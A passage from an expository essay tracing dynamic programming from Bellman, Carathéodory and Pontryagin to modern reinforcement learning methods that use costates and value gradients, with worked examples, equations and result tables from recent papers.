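Isaacs came to regard the tenet as a truism and mentioned it only by title in a later book. He regretted this when Bellman's and Pontryagin's principles became famous. Wendell Fleming, a colleague of Isaacs and Bellman, remembered a seminar at which Isaacs said that his own methods could also solve the problem Bellman had just solved. Bellman disagreed, and both repeated themselves several times. Isaacs finally said, "If the Bellman says it three times, it must be true", adapting a line from Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*.

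### Bellman and the gold mines

Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming began with decisions made in stages under uncertainty. In passages from his autobiography reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman says that a colleague suggested the subject in the summer of 1949. He also says that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 to hide mathematical research from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". His account of the name can't be entirely right, because Wilson took office in 1953 and Bellman had already used the name in the title of a 1952 paper.

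One early problem concerned two gold mines and a delicate machine. In the first mine, which holds an amount x, the machine works with probability p and extracts a fraction r of the gold. Otherwise it breaks for good and extracts nothing. The second mine holds y, and the corresponding numbers are q and s. The largest expected amount of gold is

f(x, y) = max{ p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)], q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)] }

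Suppose the first mine holds 100 and the second 60, the machine extracts half of what a mine holds, and it survives with probability 0.8 in the first mine and 0.9 in the second. The first mine has the larger immediate expected gain, 40 compared with 27. But mining the first and then the second gives an expected total of 40 + 0.8 × 27 = 61.6, while the reverse order gives 27 + 0.9 × 40 = 63. The best rule is to divide each mine's immediate expected gain by its probability of breaking the machine and choose the mine with the larger result. Here the results are 200 and 270, so the owner should start with the second mine.

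The mines represented repeated bombing strikes. Bellman noticed that the answer was easiest to express as a decision, without a formula for f. This led to the idea that the solution to such a problem is a policy.

Others had already used similar recursions. Klein's *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (2007) describes how Pierre Massé, an engineer in wartime France, worked out how much water to release from reservoirs each month to save coal. He compared the benefit of releasing a little more water now with the expected benefit of keeping it. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak published a recursive method for managing stocks of spare parts. Klein credits Bellman with extending this approach to many kinds of decision.

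Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, states the principle of optimality: whatever the first state and decision are, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results. Bernoulli's argument was narrower, covering only the pieces of a curve that was already optimal. When outcomes are random, Bellman writes, it makes no sense to maximise the return itself, so "we must agree" to use some average. He thus treats the use of expected value as a convention, whereas the reward hypothesis makes it part of what a goal means.

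The same paper describes a way to improve a policy step by step, which Bellman called approximation in policy space. Suppose an investor divides an amount x between two uses at every stage. Each unit in the first use earns 3 and leaves 0.5 to invest again, while each unit in the second earns 2 and leaves 0.8. Always choosing the first use earns a total of 6x, or 6 per unit. If later stages are worth 6 per unit, a unit is now worth 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 in the first use and 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 in the second. Repeating the calculation with 6.8 in place of 6 gives 7.44, and the estimates keep rising towards 10, the value per unit of always choosing the second use.

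### A new view of the calculus of variations

Bellman first tried to solve control problems with the calculus of variations. In the passages Dreyfus reprints, he complains that a small change in a problem could completely change its solution, and that simple limits on the controls made the analysis very difficult. He developed dynamic programming for random processes and did not at first think of applying it to deterministic control.

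Bellman (1954), in *Dynamic Programming and a New Formalism in the Calculus of Variations*, makes that connection. The classical method looks for the best continuation from one fixed position, whereas Bellman looks for "the optimal first step from any position". Let V(s, τ) be the largest total obtainable from s in the remaining time τ. If the agent chooses its velocity u, splitting off a very short first step gives

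∂V/∂τ = max over u of [ r(s, u) + u ∂V/∂s ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the first equation below, and substituting this back gives the second:

∂V/∂s = −∂r/∂u
∂V/∂τ = r − u ∂r/∂u

Differentiating the first with respect to τ and the second with respect to s must give the same result, because the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. Along a path on which the remaining time runs down, this requirement becomes

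d/dt(∂r/∂u) = ∂r/∂s

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation, with the reward in place of the Lagrangian. Guo and Schölkopf start from conditions on a path and try to derive the Bellman equation. Bellman derived the path conditions from his equation instead, which is safer. The calculation still assumes that V and the best velocity are smooth, as Bellman acknowledges.

A limit on u causes no difficulty in the equation for V, because the maximum is taken over fewer choices. Bellman points out in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that in the classical method, a control at its limit can vary in only one direction, so inequalities replace the usual equations. In *Functional Equations in the Theory of Dynamic Programming—VI*, Bellman (1955) then used the recursion to prove, under weaker conditions than the classical theory needs, that the best total for a process in small steps converges as the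 steps shrink.

### Multipliers as prices

Bellman also used Lagrange multipliers, though for a different purpose from Guo and Schölkopf. *Dynamic Programming and Lagrange Multipliers* (Bellman, 1956) considers how to divide several limited resources among a series of activities. The state must include how much of each resource remains, and the computers of the time had too little memory to handle more than a few resources.

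The remedy is to drop the limits on some of the resources and instead subtract a penalty λ from the return for each unit used. The state then no longer has to include those resources. With two resources and 100 possible amounts of each, the original table has 10,000 entries per step. Penalizing one resource reduces this to 100 entries for each value of λ, or 2,000 for 20 values. The planner then looks for the λ at which the agent uses the amount available.

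Such a price may not exist. Suppose an activity returns 1 if it gets one unit of a resource and 4 if it gets two. At any price below 2, the agent buys two units, and at any higher price it buys none, so no price makes it buy exactly one. Szepesvári identified this problem with weighting rewards. Bellman's short paper leaves such details for later work.

Unlike the multipliers in Guo and Schölkopf's derivation, these enforce limits on resources, and Bellman uses them alongside the recursion, not to derive it.

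### The classical conditions from one equation

Stuart Dreyfus, who worked with Bellman at RAND, showed how much of the older theory follows from the Bellman equation. Dreyfus (1960), in *Dynamic programming and the calculus of variations*, derives the main classical conditions from it, including the multiplier rule for constrained problems. When the agent chooses its velocity, the equation is

max over u of [ ∂V/∂t + r(s, u) + u ∂V/∂s ] = 0

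and we can obtain several of the conditions by asking what a maximum requires.

| Requirement | Condition on the path | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The first derivative is zero all along the path | d/dt(∂r/∂u) = ∂r/∂s | Euler–Lagrange |
| The second derivative is not positive | ∂²r/∂u² ≤ 0 | Legendre |
| No other velocity w gives a larger bracket | r(s, w) − r(s, u) − (w − u)∂r/∂u ≤ 0 | Weierstrass |
| V has one slope at a corner in the path | ∂r/∂u is the same before and after | Erdmann |
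| V has no slope at a free end without a final reward | ∂r/∂u = 0 at the end | Natural boundary |

The zigzagging boat from earlier had the reward −s² − (u² − 1)². Staying still satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation but violates Legendre's condition, because ∂²r/∂u² is 4 when u = 0. The zigzags satisfy Erdmann's condition, because ∂r/∂u is zero at velocities of both 1 and −1.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Dynamic Programming and the Calculus of Variations*, argues that dynamic programming makes many classical results simple and intuitive. However, the 1960 derivations were formal, in that they assumed the necessary derivatives existed. *Variational methods in problems of control and programming* (1961), another RAND paper, worked in the opposite direction. It turned a control problem into a classical one, found reasonable conditions under which the value function is smooth enough, and used them to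 prove Bellman's equation rigorously.

### Pontryagin's group in Moscow

Lev Pontryagin was a leading topologist who turned to applied mathematics around 1952, partly under pressure from the Communist Party organisation at the Steklov Institute. According to Pesch and Plail, his group met members of the Soviet air force in 1955 and discussed how to intercept an aircraft in the least time, the same kind of problem that Hestenes had studied. Pontryagin took the first important step towards the maximum principle "during three sleepless nights", and published the principle with Vladimir Boltyanskii and Revaz Gamkrelidze in 1956.

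Their principle allows controls to reach their limits. Take a mass on a spring whose position x satisfies ẍ + x = u, where the force u lies between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to bring it to rest at 0 as quickly as possible. With v for velocity, the control Hamiltonian is

H = λ₁v + λ₂(u − x)

H is linear in u, so its maximum is at u = 1 when λ₂ is positive and at u = −1 when λ₂ is negative. The costate equations are λ̇₁ = λ₂ and λ̇₂ = −λ₁, so λ₂ is a sine wave with period 2π. The best control therefore always uses full force, and successive changes of direction are π units of time apart. The derivative of H with respect to u is λ₂, which is zero only at the moments when the force changes direction, so searching for a control that makes H stationary would fail.

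The 1956 paper presented the principle as a sufficient condition for a control to be optimal, at least compared with nearby paths. Gamkrelidze proved that it is both necessary and sufficient for linear problems, but Boltyanskii showed in 1958 that it is only necessary in general. Boltyanskii later complained that he had been made to give Pontryagin too much credit.

Both men told Pesch and Plail that the group had not known of the comparable conditions in the calculus of variations. Pesch and Plail think not knowing them helped, since Hestenes, who knew the classical theory well, kept its restrictions. Some mathematicians regarded the new principle as a minor addition to that theory, and the 1961 RAND paper describes it as a translation of Weierstrass's condition. Sussmann and Willems disagree. The standard classical problem allows any curve between the two ends, and the difficulty comes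 from the Lagrangian. In a minimum-time problem, the Lagrangian is just 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from the limits on how the state can move.

### Who discovered the Bellman equation?

Pesch argues that the Bellman equation either appears in or follows immediately from work Carathéodory did about two decades before optimal control became a subject. Fleming, whom Pesch quotes, wrote that dynamic programming and a principle of optimality were implicit in Carathéodory's work, "which Bellman overlooked". Fleming also guessed that Isaacs and Bellman made their discoveries independently, although they worked in the same place at the same time.

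Carathéodory has priority for smooth, deterministic processes in continuous time, because his equation and Bellman's differ only in sign and notation. But most of the problems in the 1954 papers are not of this kind. The gold-mine equation, for example, involves a choice between two mines and a machine that breaks at random, so it has no direction to vary and no single path to follow. Carathéodory's S is used to prove that a curve is best, whereas Bellman's recursion, which he developed with digital computers in mind, also gives a way to calculate the best policy. Massé, Arrow, Harris and Marschak had parts of this too, so Bellman's main contribution was to recognise that one method applied to all these problems.

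Bellman was sceptical of tidy histories, including that of dynamic programming. In his autobiography, he admits that he missed its application to control theory for several years, and observes that "scientific developments can always be made logical and rational with sufficient hindsight".

### From returns to reinforcement learning

Problems in the calculus of variations usually involved minimising a quantity such as time, and Massé and the inventory researchers minimised costs. Bellman's papers of the early 1950s, on investments and gold, maximised a "return". In 1957, he published the model that became the Markov decision process. Ronald Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* attached a reward to each transition and gave a method that calculates the full value of each policy before improving it. In the investment example, this method would go straight from 6 to 10.

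Many control engineers still minimise costs, as Todorov does, rather than maximise rewards. Changing the sign of every cost turns the problem into one of maximising rewards, with the same best policy. The word "reward" suited researchers who studied learning by trial and error, since psychologists already used it for what animals receive in experiments.

Howard's method requires the transition probabilities. In 1977, Paul Werbos proposed learning approximate solutions to the equations of dynamic programming, and called the approach heuristic dynamic programming. Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, introduced Q-learning, which learns from experience without knowing the probabilities. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a small fraction α of the way towards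 a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In the discounted machine problem, a good machine is worth 25 and a worn one 15. Once the learner has accurate estimates of these values, running a good machine produces a target of 9 + 0.8 × 25 = 29 if the machine stays good and 9 + 0.8 × 15 = 21 if it wears out. Each outcome happens half the time, so the estimate settles around 25. The average over many steps replaces the expected value in the Bellman equation.

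In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls that Andrew Barto happened to be on sabbatical at the same Cambridge college in spring 1989, read an early draft of his thesis and passed it to Richard Sutton. Barto became its external examiner, and the three then wrote two papers explaining Barto and Sutton's learning methods in terms of dynamic programming. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a simple and direct way to find optimal controls for a system whose transition probabilities are unknown.

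In a textbook passage that *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020) reproduces, Sutton and Barto trace research on optimal control through Bellman to Hamilton and Jacobi. They describe this research and research on trial-and-error learning as two largely separate lines that came together in the late 1980s, along with a third line on learning from the difference between successive predictions.

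## Learning algorithms that use the slope of the value function

Solving Pontryagin's conditions means matching states that run forwards with costates that run backwards, which Lee describes as the main computational difficulty of this approach. Learning algorithms can start with a guess at the actions and repeat the three steps that improved the boat's path earlier:

1. Carry out the actions and record the states.
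2. Calculate the costates backwards along that path.
3. Change each action a little in the direction that increases the control Hamiltonian.

We knew the rule for the boat's next state, but a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't know the rule for its own. It can still do the first step by acting, but for the other two it has to estimate the derivatives ∂f/∂s and ∂f/∂a.

Q-learning doesn't need these derivatives, because it computes its target from observed rewards and states and the agent's current value estimates. It therefore works with random transitions, discrete states such as chess positions, and discontinuous rewards. But each transition provides only one number to learn from, while a costate contains a slope for every state variable.

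When actions are continuous, finding the maximum in Q-learning's target is difficult, so many methods train two networks. The critic estimates Q from the Bellman equation, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase Q. Without chance or discounting, ∂Q/∂a equals ∂H/∂a with the slope of V as the costate. An actor-critic method therefore follows the same slope as the three-step scheme, but gets it from a learned critic instead of from derivatives of the dynamics. Which method works better depends on whether the agent can learn the critic or the dynamics more accurately.

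### Fixed sequences of actions

Eberhard and colleagues learn a fixed sequence of actions. They run each sequence in the real system, which in their experiments is a simulator, and use a model only for the derivatives. To see why this helps, suppose the boat is 1 kilometre off course and its only reward is −s² after two steps. In a faulty model, each action moves the boat only 0.8 times as far as it really does. Planning entirely with this model would give a total steer of 1.25 and leave the boat 0.25 kilometres past the course. With real runs and only the derivatives taken from the model, the method keeps adjusting the actions until the boat's actual final distance from the course is zero.

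They prove that the method converges if the derivatives are accurate enough and the total reward is smooth. The relative error they allow shrinks by at least a factor of three for each step further along the path, because errors can grow during the backward pass. The theorem also assumes that all the reward comes at the end. They say this loses no generality, since the state can include a running total of the reward.

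However, their proof needs at least as many action variables as state variables, unless the derivatives are exact. The original boat, which also loses reward along the way, has one action variable and two state variables, counting the running total, so the proof doesn't cover it when the model is faulty. With the faulty model, the method settles on actions of about −0.55 and −0.20 instead of −0.6 and −0.2. The total is only slightly worse, at −1.606 instead of −1.6, but the method has not converged to a stationary path. The proof also doesn't cover their main test with an imperfect model, because that test has four state variables and one action variable.

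In that test, a cart has one second, divided into 100 steps, to swing a pole upright. Eberhard and colleagues used models with randomly altered masses, lengths and friction. Planning entirely with the model was reliable only when the model was exact, while their method still worked when the model had considerable errors. When they replaced the model with a small neural network trained on 1,000 runs, only their method solved the task.

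They also estimated the derivatives without a model, by repeating a sequence with small random changes and fitting a straight-line relationship at each step. With 10 runs per update, this did as well as using the exact derivatives. Two methods that used only the total reward of each run needed about twice as many runs. Another version reused earlier runs, needed only one new run per update and learned much faster.

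Eberhard and colleagues compared this last version with soft actor-critic, a standard actor-critic method that adds an entropy bonus, on a simulated four-legged ant and a running half-cheetah. The two methods earned similar returns over 100 steps, even though the starting position varied and a fixed sequence of actions can't respond to it. The researchers tuned one setting of their method for each robot but left soft actor-critic at its defaults. The result also depends on the robots being stable, so that small disturbances don't grow. Eberhard and colleagues point out that a fixed sequence can't normally keep a pole balanced, or play Go, where each move has to respond to the opponent's.

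### Replacing the critic

In *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a policy, so the agent can respond to its current state. They train a neural network to predict the next state, run the policy for a few imagined steps, compute the costates backwards through the network, and adjust the policy to improve the control Hamiltonian. The method uses no critic, and it requires a known reward and no randomness.

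In one set of tests, every method had to learn from a fixed collection of random transitions. One of the three competing methods was MOPO, which also learns a model.

| Task | Hamiltonian actor-critic | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with quadratic rewards | −15.0 | −16.5 |
| Pendulum | −803.0 | −999.8 |
| Mountain car | −83.5 | −94.3 |
| Swimming robot | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Hopping robot | 167.8 | 210.3 (MOPO) |

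MOPO's results on the hopping robot had a standard deviation of 203, so its lead there is uncertain. The mountain-car result is less impressive than it looks, because an average score of −83.5 means the car typically finished far from the goal, as did the competitors' cars. The car's final reward is 100 × (its position − the goal's position), and accelerating subtracts at most 20 over the whole run, so a car that stays at the bottom scores about −97 and one that reaches the goal scores at least −20. The car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other, but the imagined runs covered only 5 of the 200 steps, which is probably too few to show that moving away from the goal can help later.

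When the agents could collect new data, Gu and colleagues also compared their method with a critic trained on several imagined steps at a time. On the swimming robot, the results were:

| Method | Return | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 37.5 | 0.011 |
| Three critics | 41.1 | 0.021 |
| Five critics | 45.9 | 0.030 |
| Hamiltonian actor-critic | 44.4 | 0.017 |

So an ordinary method can do slightly better, but it needs five critics and nearly twice the computation.

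Gu and colleagues attribute their results to a theorem that the largest error in H is smaller than the largest error in a critic's Q. The proof assumes that H is constant along an optimal path. That holds in continuous time, and they cite a midpoint scheme that keeps H constant in discrete time, but their algorithm uses an ordinary next-state rule. For the two-step boat, H changes from −1.84 at the first step to −0.28 at the second. H and Q also agree only in their slopes, so a smaller error in H needn't lead to better actions. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

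The hopping robot illustrates a difficulty for any method that relies on slopes. It earns a bonus of 1 at each step while it stays within safe limits, and the run ends if it leaves them. The slope of this bonus is zero everywhere except at the limits, where the slope doesn't exist, so the costates don't indicate that the robot is about to fail. Gu and colleagues report slow learning on this task. The ant has a similar bonus, which the method of Eberhard and colleagues ignores. Q-learning can handle such a bonus because the lost rewards lower the value of the states that lead to failure.

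### Scientific problems with little data

Nguyen and Bajaj's algorithm, differential policy optimization, avoids the backward pass. It describes each point on a path by its state and costate. A network learns a score for these points, and the slopes of the score determine the next point, as the slopes of the Hamiltonian do in mechanics. The algorithm needs the reward only at points it visits, so it suits simulations that return the reward but not its derivatives.

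They tested it on three scientific problems in which each action simply changes the state: improving the outline of a shape, adjusting values on a grid, and finding a low-energy arrangement of a small molecule. They compared it with six standard algorithms, each with two different rewards. They also compared it with the six algorithms on three classic control tasks.

| Task | Better score | Nguyen and Bajaj | Best baseline |
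|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Lower | 6.30 | 6.37 |
| Grid | Lower | 6.05 | 6.47 |
| Molecule | Lower | 53.4 | 68.2 |
| Pendulum | Higher | −0.0042 | −0.0011 |
| Mountain car | Higher | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Higher | 0.135 | 0.124 |

They describe the difference on the shape task as too small to separate the two methods. On mountain car, their algorithm came fifth out of seven. Its clearest win is on the molecule, where simulations take a lot of computation and each algorithm trained on only 5,000 steps. Four of the twelve baselines finished at almost the same energy, about 1,842, which suggests that they had hardly begun to learn. The result is therefore evidence that the algorithm learns quickly from little data, but not that it would still win with more.

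Their guarantees require smooth dynamics and can require an enormous amount of data. With d variables in the state and action together, the general bound on the number of episodes grows as 1/ε²ᵈ⁺⁴, where ε is the permitted error. For d = 10, halving the error multiplies the bound by about 17 million. Under much stronger assumptions about the score, the factor is only 64. As we saw earlier, the derivation's stationarity condition doesn't select the best action for the reward that Nguyen and Bajaj use, so the good results don't confirm the derivation.

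### Training a network to output slopes

Werbos, who proposed heuristic dynamic programming, also developed dual heuristic programming, in which the critic outputs the slope of V for each state variable instead of V itself. *The Importance of Clipping in Neurocontrol by Direct Gradient Descent* (2013) notes that such a critic lets the agent learn during a run, whereas with backpropagation it has to wait until the run ends. The critic's target is the slope of the immediate reward plus the discounted slope of the next value, so it still needs derivatives of the dynamics. As *The Voltage Regulation of Boost Converters Using Dual Heuristic Programming* (2020) shows, the target also includes the effect of the state on the action, which the envelope theorem lets us omit only when the policy is optimal. *Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2008) argues that the slopes matter in value-based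 learning, not the values. Methods that learn slopes can still diverge, as examples in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (2011) show.

An ordinary critic can have accurate values and useless slopes. For the boat, the estimate −1.5s² + 0.01 sin(1000s) is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 10, while the correct slope at s = 0.4 is −1.2. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026) makes the same point about critics in finance and trains its own on both values and slopes. In *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on both reduced the errors in both on a small control problem. It also made early learning faster and smoother than with standard soft actor-critic, though in a simulator that supplies derivatives. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic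 environments* (2026) extends the idea to random transitions by learning a model of one step, so the simulator doesn't have to supply derivatives.

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, use slopes to train the memory of agents that can't observe the full state. They argue that the memory should track the costate, since the best action depends on it, and they train the memory to predict the slope of the critic. On a small problem with known costates, training on reward alone rarely put information about the costate into the memory beyond what a linear formula could extract from the state. Adding the slope prediction nearly always did. It also improved the walking of two simulated humanoid robots, even with types of memory whose equations don't match the costate recursion. The slope may therefore help mainly as an extra training signal, whether or not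 the memory works like a costate.

### Costates inside the policy

Several methods from 2026 use costates where the derivatives are known. A flow policy starts with random noise and turns it into an action through many small steps, with a neural network giving the direction of each step. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains that such a policy is hard to train because the critic evaluates only the finished action, while training requires a direction for every earlier step. Choosing these directions is itself a control problem, in which the unfinished action is the state, the network controls how it changes, and the critic's estimate is the final reward.

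*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) trains the critic with the Bellman equation, then passes the critic's slope backwards through the steps that produced the action. A neural network computes these steps, so the method can calculate their derivatives without a model of the environment. It takes the derivatives from the original policy's network rather than the one it is training, which makes learning more stable. The Bellman equation accounts for the environment's chance events and unknown dynamics, so the costates only have to deal with a smooth process inside the agent. The critic's slope still has to be accurate, because its errors carry through to every step.

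*Learning While Deploying* (2026) uses the method to train policies for a fleet of robots. *QAMM* (Gong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to policies that produce an action with only two calls to the network, and reports results competitive with strong flow policies on ten tasks in which a simulated humanoid navigates a maze.
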